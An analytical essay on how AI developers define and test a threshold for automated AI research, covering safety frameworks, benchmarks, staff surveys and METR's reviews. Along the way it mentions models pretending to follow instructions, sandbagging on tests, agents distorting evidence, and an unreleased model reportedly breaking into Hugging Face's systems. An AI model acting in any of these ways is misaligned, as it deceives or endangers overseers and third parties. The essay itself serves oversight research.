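In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

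Both statements can be true, because the doubling test applies to progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Projected progress has counted since version 2.0, when Anthropic still described the threshold as something a model could do. Since version 3.1, the test has been about the pace of AI progress, which depends on many models, the staff who use them and the chips available. A company can therefore meet it before any single model stands out. This helps the test serve as an early warning, because the company can respond without waiting for a finished model.

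It is hard to tell when progress has doubled, however, because estimates of the speed-up are imprecise. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold".

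According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also made its own estimate, which put progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

On a strict reading of version 3.4, if the rate of progress has only just doubled, AI must account for the whole increase, not just most of it. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI caused three quarters of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.25 times as fast as before, so the actual rate is only 1.6 times the rate without AI. But Anthropic also says that automation need only plausibly be a "substantial" cause of the doubling, which would be an odd condition to add if AI already had to explain all of it. These two parts of the definition are hard to reconcile, and a company near the threshold could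 conclude that it had or had not crossed it, depending on which part it emphasized.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. Under that version, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses the research threshold, and some of the company's commitments apply only to such models. This definition works less well now that the company can meet the threshold through its rate of progress, rather than only through what a single model can do, because it no longer determines which model should get the label.

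## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others define it

Like Anthropic, OpenAI first defined automated AI research as part of a broader concern about models that act on their own. OpenAI (2023) first published its Preparedness Framework, as a beta, in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN risk, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy included self-improvement, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down.

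A model reached the High level of autonomy if it could do new machine-learning work on OpenAI's own code that would be a significant step towards improving itself, such as collecting and labelling new data and fine-tuning a model on it. It reached the Critical level if it could do AI research with no human help, from choosing a direction to improving the algorithms. But a model could also reach either level through survival skills alone, so a High or Critical rating didn't necessarily mean it could do AI research.

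OpenAI reasoned that a model able to do research by itself might set off an intelligence explosion, in which it would find more efficient algorithms, improve greatly in a short time, and so reach the Critical level in the other areas too. OpenAI also feared that such a model might come to understand how the company trained and tested it, and that the company might then be unable to tell whether the model was following instructions or only pretending to. These are early versions of the two main arguments for the threshold, one about limits on other capabilities and the other about oversight.

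### OpenAI's two levels since 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into separate categories. Self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Self-copying and long autonomous tasks became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it saw a risk of rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and could cause severe harm that is hard to predict. That is a good reason to worry about acceleration, but it is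 in tension with the requirement that a tracked danger be measurable.

On paper, self-improvement would fit just as well among OpenAI's Research Categories, some of which cover abilities that do no direct harm but could undermine safeguards against other dangers. This is close to the argument about upper bounds. But Research Categories have no thresholds, so OpenAI would not have set a level in advance at which to act.

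A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. This fixed baseline is an advantage over Anthropic's comparison with a world without AI help, which nobody can observe. OpenAI treats the High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and doesn't connect it to any particular harm. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that will be needed at the Critical level.

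If each such assistant is worth a second researcher, research effort doubles. In Anthropic's example, where chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, this would make overall progress 1.26 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on how much the extra effort duplicates existing work. A month of testing falls behind when progress is about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's High level is therefore close to the point where ordinary testing can't keep up, although OpenAI doesn't explain the level that way.

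The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it:

- The leading indicator is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist.
- The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The company must be able to keep up this pace for several months.

OpenAI treats automated AI research as a threshold because it believes new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its current oversight to identify and deal with them. These include risks to human control of the AI system itself. Like Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI worries that it would discover such risks too late.

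### Whether the Critical level comes too late

In May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that both indicators leave it too late to act. The critic dismisses the leading indicator because a model meets it only by doing AI research better than the best people. Most of the criticism is about the lagging one. OpenAI doesn't define "several months", so the critic takes it to mean six, and assumes that progress jumps straight to five times the old pace and stays there:

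6 months × 5 = 30 months, or two and a half years of progress.

The critic's own figure of about three years is a little high for those assumptions. Half a year of that progress would have happened anyway, so the acceleration adds two years. If "several" means three months, both figures halve.

OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Six months at the faster pace would produce six or seven generations, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3. At that pace, a developer would use up the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy in only five weeks, and would use up about five such margins before meeting the indicator.

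A sudden jump is also the most favourable case for OpenAI. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, the company would make three years of progress in that year. Six more months at the full pace would bring the total to five and a half years of progress in 18 months. A company whose progress levelled off at four times the old pace would never meet the lagging indicator.

The critic's other main complaint is that nobody can measure either indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generation or describe a test for a superhuman research scientist. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it the following April. The step took 14 weeks if it ended with the announcement and 31 if it ended with the release, so a fifth of that time could be about three weeks or about six.

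A fivefold acceleration would probably be larger than the measurement error, although the critic suggests it might not be. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms become more efficient has a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a range of about a factor of three, which could hide a doubling but probably not a fivefold change. METR's recent estimate of a speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times also leaves a doubling in doubt but clearly excludes a fivefold one. OpenAI's fivefold indicator would be met later than Anthropic's doubling, but a company would find it harder to argue that it hadn't met it.

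The critic instead proposes a halt once a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would measure this, because self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. The critic expects models to reach the threshold in about two years, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every three and a half months. Starting from the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, that forecast is about right if "two months" means calendar time, or 1,440 hours. If it means two months of 40-hour weeks, or about 350 hours, models would get there in only 15 or 16 months. This threshold therefore also needs a careful definition, as well as much longer test tasks than METR had.

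### What the leading indicator adds

In OpenAI's defence, either indicator is enough to reach the Critical level. A superhuman research agent would qualify as soon as anyone recognised it as one, even if it had not yet sped up anything. The lagging indicator is then a backstop for an ability that the tests missed, so it can reasonably favour clear evidence over early warning. OpenAI also says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need extreme caution, and that it will start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It expects to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches the High level.

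The critic is therefore too quick to ignore the leading indicator. A superhuman agent that has just finished training hasn't yet produced two and a half years of progress, and the company can still decide how to use it.

This defence depends on the leading indicator being met first, which may not happen. If the supply of chips keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve nearly eight times as fast as before to make overall progress five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI that does 90 percent of the research could make it up to ten times as fast. That AI might still be worse than people at the remaining tenth, such as choosing which ideas deserve a large training run. It could take the company past the lagging indicator without being a superhuman research scientist.

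There is also roughly an even chance that full automation would fall short of OpenAI's fivefold pace, since Forethought's median estimate is that it would make software progress eight times as fast at first. In that case, only the leading indicator would detect the automation.

The two indicators cover some of each other's gaps, but neither covers a company that progresses at two to four times the old pace while people still direct the research. At those speeds, month-long tests already fail, and OpenAI can rely only on its High level.

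Forecasts are also a weak substitute for an indicator. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI failed to foresee hacking ability rather than research ability, but a rule about models "forecasted to reach" a threshold depends on the same kind of judgement.

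### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level in any category. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

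OpenAI didn't say whether the self-improvement thresholds would change, and it doesn't seem to have published a new framework by early December. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models it released in mid-November, still uses the three categories of the 2025 framework. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the report at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement.

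OpenAI appears to have reached a Critical level before making the update it had expected to make first. It did respond by tightening its security and slowing some training. But the order of events makes it harder to excuse a late or vague threshold by saying that the company will improve it in time. Fast progress in AI research would leave even less time to revise it.

### Google DeepMind and the risk of misuse

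Google DeepMind has had two levels for AI research since it published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Originally, a model reached the first level if it could speed up research at a leading laboratory, for instance by making algorithmic progress three times as fast. It reached the second if it could automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

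The company revised both levels in February 2025. Its new example for the first level was overall AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, doubling overall progress takes a threefold speed-up in algorithms, so the new bar may not be lower than the old threefold figure.

In the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, the first level, "acceleration", has no numerical threshold. A model reaches it when people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind therefore has to decide what counts as substantial. The February version also covered a model that could be used in this way, whether or not anyone had done so. Without that alternative, a model can reach the level only after progress has sped up, too late for the level to serve as an early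 warning.

The second level, now called "automation", can serve as such a warning. A model reaches it when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. This is close to the tripwire that Karnofsky proposed in 2024. The word "any" can be read in two ways. If one team is enough, a model that could replace a small team working on data quality would meet the level. If the model must be able to replace every such team, it must also match the people who plan Google's largest training runs.

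Google DeepMind's cost limit is also stricter than Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the cost of the staff. Google DeepMind sets the limit at equal cost, so it would reach its threshold at about the time it had a financial reason to start replacing people.

Google DeepMind presents both levels mainly as a misuse risk. Someone with access to a model at the acceleration level could move on to more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities. At the automation level, anyone with enough computing power might soon have AI that exceeds every other threshold on the company's list. A stolen model that scores low on a biology test is therefore still dangerous if the thief has enough chips to improve it. Of the reasons companies have published, this comes closest to explaining why a low score in one area offers little protection once a model can do research.

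Defining the risk only as misuse would leave out the developer's own research, since Google's staff are not misusing a model when they use it to build a better one. Yet this research is where progress is likely to speed up first and where people may lose track of how AI is built. The September 2025 version partly fills this gap by adding the risk that models at these levels might take harmful actions nobody asked for, especially since Google DeepMind would probably use them in its own development work. The company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment for that reason.

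### Amazon, Magic and Microsoft

A model crosses Amazon's threshold for automated research if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, such as faster development of CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods. No other company on METR's list connects research ability so directly to the dangers it might produce.

This definition has the advantage of focusing on harm. A model that automated only research into more efficient chatbots wouldn't count. But to apply the distinction, Amazon would have to know what the next models will be able to do, and the threshold exists because nobody can be sure of that in advance. A model that can build better models in general can probably build dangerous ones. The threshold also comes very late because it requires full automation. By the earlier calculation, AI that does as little as 38 percent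 of the research could disrupt a month-long test.

Magic is concerned about the unsafe spread or enhancement of other dangerous abilities, which is a more general form of Amazon's concern. Magic sells coding models, and improving them for customers also brings them closer to the threshold, so the company can't treat research ability as a side effect to be trained away.

Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy", a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks on its own. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 arrangement and has a similar drawback, because a model can speed up research without being very autonomous. For example, a model that needs a person to check its work every hour could still make a research team much faster. But a model does need a good deal of autonomy to take over long research projects, so Microsoft's category suits concerns about oversight better than concerns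 about speed.

| Company and year of policy | Category | A model crosses the threshold when | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (High) | AI self-improvement | It helps as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Critical) | AI self-improvement | It is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Risks emerge faster than oversight can identify them |
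| Google DeepMind, 2025 (acceleration) | Machine-learning research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Misuse to reach more powerful models |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 (automation) | Machine-learning research | It can do all the work of any Google AI team at about the same cost | Anyone with enough chips soon passes the other thresholds |
| Amazon, 2025 | Automated AI research | It can replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks | Models with greater CBRN and cyber risks |
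| Magic, 2024 | AI research | It can speed up AI research enough to be dangerous | Unsafe spread or enhancement of other abilities |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Advanced autonomy | It can do expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research | Powerful models acting without people |
| Meta, 2025 | None | No threshold | Counted when testing for other dangers |

Only OpenAI's lagging indicator includes a number for the pace of progress. Under the other definitions, testers could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

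### A threshold or an allowance

In its 2025 policy, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works back to the abilities that would let someone cause them. Meta sets no threshold for automated research because it isn't an outcome of that kind. Instead, the company considers whether automated research could raise a model's abilities in the areas it tests.

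OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inspire its five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. The two companies thus began with similar standards but reached opposite conclusions about automated AI research. They differ over whether rapid acceleration of AI research is a danger in itself or only a cause of other dangers.

There is a good case for Meta's approach. The argument about upper bounds only requires developers to widen their safety margins when a model is good at research. An allowance in each test could cover both what testers missed and how much the model will improve before the next test. Developers wouldn't need to agree on what a doubling of progress means, which Anthropic has found hard to define.

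The safety margin can also differ from one danger to another. Suppose a developer tests every six months, and its model is two years of normal progress below the threshold for biological weapons but only nine months below the one for cyberattacks. The model will stay below the biological weapons threshold until the next test if progress is less than four times as fast as normal, but it will reach the cyberattack threshold by then if progress is one and a half times as fast. A single research threshold set at double the normal pace would therefore come too late for cyberattacks and earlier than necessary for biological weapons. It might also place heavy restrictions on a model whose only unusual ability was making software cheaper to train.

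Choosing the size of the allowance is easy for a speed-up of 20 percent but much harder for full automation, where Forethought's range for the initial speed-up of software progress is 2 to 32 times. If that speed-up lasted six months and the supply of chips grew as before, the developer would make between ten months and nearly ten years of normal progress before its next test. An allowance at the top of that range would be larger than the gap in almost any area, so the developer would have to treat the model as potentially over every threshold at once. An allowance that large would have the same effect as a threshold for automated research, but nobody would have announced in advance where that threshold was.

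A developer also needs a test before it can add an allowance. OpenAI and Anthropic are partly worried about new risks that nobody has listed, and there is no test for those. If a customer uses Meta's model to improve another model, no allowance on the biology score of Meta's model would fix the problem, because the score doesn't measure the improved model. A larger allowance doesn't help much either if AI agents have distorted the evidence. A developer could try to allow for false results, but it would have to guess how far agents could mislead it in every area, and one serious deception could affect all of them.

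Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold more easily than to an allowance for automated research, which is one judgement among many in a test report. They can ask whether the company has crossed the threshold, and complain if it changes the definition shortly beforehand, as Anthropic did in July 2026. A company under pressure to release a model could set the allowance close to zero without breaking any rule.

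The last argument for a threshold is that developers need time to prepare. A developer can't put strong security in place on the day a biology test comes out badly. OpenAI uses its High level as the point by which this work should be well advanced. An allowance makes a developer act earlier in each area, but it doesn't set a point at which to start preparing for all of them together.

A developer could easily use both an allowance and a separate threshold. OpenAI already uses an allowance for a related problem, which it calls sandbagging. If a model can deliberately underperform on tests, testers must either find a way around this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The same approach would work for modest gains from automated research, with different allowances for biology and cyberattacks. The separate threshold would apply once the developer could no longer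 justify any particular allowance. By the earlier calculations, that point probably comes well before progress reaches five times its old pace, and perhaps before the pace doubles.

Half of the companies that METR surveyed in December 2025 had no threshold for automated research. These were Cohere, G42, Meta, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. At least three of the six had capability thresholds for other dangers. Cohere sells models to businesses and focuses on the risks of business use, and several of the others weren't competing to build the most capable models. The threshold could still matter for such companies, because a company that trails the leaders can use their models to do its research and may then improve faster than its own staff could manage. The omission is harder to justify for Meta and xAI, which had the chips to run a large automated research programme.

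## How developers test whether a model has crossed the threshold

Most definitions of the threshold refer to a model that can replace researchers, faster progress, or both. A developer can test whether a model could replace researchers before releasing it, but faster progress shows up only in the company's research results, often months later. Developers first tested models on engineering tasks, turned to the opinions of their staff once the tasks became too easy for models, and now increasingly measure their own research.

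### Engineering tasks and saturation

In a typical test, an agent spends several hours on a self-contained AI engineering task, such as making a small model train faster. Testers then compare its numerical score with those of human experts who worked on the same task for a known amount of time.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, contained seven problems of this kind. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those models are long obsolete, but the pattern explains why testers wanted long tasks. Agents could try many ideas quickly, while people got more out of extra time, an advantage that matters more in research that takes weeks.

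Anthropic's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks could rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold only if the model failed it. A test stops being useful for this once it is saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is over the threshold. A model over the threshold would pass the test 99 percent of the time, and a model below it would pass 20 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent, which is a good basis for an upper bound on its capabilities. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35 percent. Now suppose models have improved so much that even those below the threshold pass 95 percent of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at about 10 percent, so it is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous, but the developer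 also can't use the result to argue that the model is safe.

Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model reached a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, and its checkpoint went up to only eight hours.

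Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tests. The company no longer gives the tests much weight and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1.

### Time horizons

A fixed set of tasks gives a pass or a fail, but METR places models on a continuous scale. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR times people on many software tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

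*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Its success rate reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A model with a long horizon may therefore still be too unreliable to work alone for a day.

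Time horizons show trends well, but they are now a poor source of upper bounds. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated the task set. A developer that needs an upper bound has to use the 98 hours, which is more than two working weeks. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR had no upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

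Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of labour because people have to do them too. With thirty month-long tasks and three people attempting each, METR would need seven and a half years of expert labour just for the human comparison. Models would probably have improved a great deal before the results were in.

### Tests closer to real research

Anthropic has built a harder test, called CoBench, from problems its engineers once had to solve. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the solution was known, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

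CoBench is a sensible prerequisite test, since a model that can't work out why a training run failed can't replace the people who can. Its results are somewhat noisy. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the older Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The 85 percent mark is also Anthropic's own judgement. More fundamentally, the test only addresses whether a model could replace people. A model that finds half of all root causes in minutes might speed up research considerably without coming near 85 percent.

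METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found the same unevenness that earlier models had shown on RE-Bench, though at a much higher level of ability. The model was markedly better than its predecessors at a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks, in which case the score would overstate its general research ability. The model was still below expert level on the tests that needed the most judgement, which were writing up an open-ended investigation and evaluating conceptual arguments.

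METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR expects real research to depend more on foresight and on creating one's own feedback than tests usually do. If that is right, high scores on tasks with quick feedback exaggerate how close a model is to replacing a researcher. Those scores are a better guide to how much the model could speed up a researcher's work.

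### Asking the staff

Anthropic's task tests were saturated, so it based its February 2026 judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

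In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey using the questions and other unpublished material. It found problems with the answers, the wording of the questions and the inference drawn from the survey.

Five of the 16 first chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of these conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have caught an employee who had misread the question in the other direction.

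One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent would both have ticked it, so even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people enter any number.

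The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor issue, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up, but considered the coarse answer options a significant one.

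METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had tested for the wrong thing. Anthropic argued that risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. But progress could still speed up a lot if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. There was some evidence on this in the survey, where the same 16 people reported that the model made them 30 to 700 percent more productive, with an average of 152 percent, according to SmarterX, an AI education company.

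Taken at face value, that average means 2.5 times the usual output. Under the earlier formula, where chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, it would make overall progress about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, enough to outpace a month-long test. A single answer of 700 percent raises the average a lot; without it, the other fifteen answers average about 115 percent. Still, the survey that Anthropic used to dismiss the threshold also gave reason for concern about the speed of progress.

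METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

I think this is the more serious finding, even though the conclusion didn't change. Months of public use can confirm a judgement later, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it releases a model. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so a model too weak to automate AI research would be too weak to automate those fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument.

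The review was itself a trial arrangement in which Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It allowed METR to disclose any redactions and made none.

### How well people judge AI's help

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own experiments. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

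The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the result is not evidence that AI slows people down today. The trial is still relevant because the developers thought AI had sped up work they had just finished, when it had slowed them down. It is harder for an employee to predict what a new model could do in three months, with tools that don't exist yet.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which developers from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believed the true savings were larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld from the trial the tasks where they expected it to help most.

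As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes the no-AI baseline in Anthropic's threshold even harder to estimate.

Participants in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, a mistake that would make the results of a productivity survey too alarming. A survey about whether AI could replace staff could produce results that are not alarming enough, since people may be slow to imagine a machine doing their job. So a developer can't correct survey results simply by subtracting a known bias.

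In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported being about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and METR suspects the fourfold figure was itself too high.

Both figures could be right. By the same formula, a fourfold gain in productivity makes overall progress about 1.65 times as fast if extra effort is worth as little as economists usually assume, and 2.5 times as fast if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Only the second result exceeds the doubling threshold, so even an accurate survey of productivity wouldn't settle whether the company had crossed it.

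### Counting the work that AI does

A company can count what AI does instead of asking people how they feel about it. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

This measure is closer than any benchmark to what the threshold is about, because it covers the company's actual research. Its weakness is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. A model may misjudge who led a project, and it may overlook the same things as the model whose work it rates. The share can also rise without people doing any less. If agents run many minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, they lead a larger share of the work, but the pace of progress may hardly change.

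The speed of the rise is more informative than the level. The share rose 25 points in six months, or about four points a month. At that pace it would have reached 38 percent in November, the level at which, under Amdahl's law, AI could begin to make software progress 1.6 times as fast. An upper bound based on the August share could therefore have stopped being valid before the company's next risk report.

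Figures about code are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's main codebases. Anthropic later put the share at more than 90 percent for September. But writing code is only part of research, and a person can still decide what a program should do when a model writes nearly every line.

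The volume of code is a worse measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. For the third quarter, it reported more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may use slightly different methods, but a fivefold gain in productivity from one quarter to the next is implausible.

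### The pace of the capability index

The most direct way to see whether AI is improving faster is to measure models' capabilities over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model doesn't have to be run on every benchmark, and new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. Anthropic keeps its own version based on internal results, on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 from June 2024 scores 130.

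In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on Anthropic's version, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, nearly 11 points, and it accounts only for the selection of benchmarks, not for any error common to all of them.

The uncertainty limits how soon anyone could notice a doubling in the pace of progress. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. If Anthropic's index normally rises at the same pace and that pace doubles, the extra gain is 3.5 points after three months and 7 after six. The extra gain would take more than nine months to exceed the width of the interval for a single model. A company can detect the change sooner by fitting a line through many models. Even so, the index would confirm an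 acceleration too late, because the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy would last only three months at double the pace.

Analysts can also fit the trend in more than one way. Claude Mythos Preview was far above the earlier trend when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic interpreted this as a one-time jump, with progress then continuing at its old pace from a higher level. Two months later, METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months.

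These accounts are more similar than they seem. If normal progress is 14 points a year, a single jump of about 13 points makes that year's total 1.9 times the usual gain. Only later models can show whether the trend line has shifted up or become steeper. Claude Fable 5.2 provided some evidence of a steeper line in November by scoring 174 on Epoch's public index. The previous record was 169, and Epoch found that the new score was above the earlier trend. The distinction matters less for a safety test, because a jump worth most of a year's progress uses up a safety margin whether or not another follows.

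METR's figure comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside check of this threshold so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

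The 95 percent interval around the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from other developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind AI is best at.

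Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from helping other developers, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have ended the disagreement.

### Attributing faster progress to automation

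A company whose models start improving twice as fast still has to work out why, because the cause may be more chips, better staff or luck.

Computing power is the easiest cause to check, because a company knows how much it used. If training compute grew no faster than before, it can't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025.

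When progress speeds up, the timing helps show whether AI is the cause. If it is, the speedup should come after staff start to rely on AI, and should be largest in the kinds of work where they use it most. If progress sped up before the agents were useful, something else must have caused it, at least at first.

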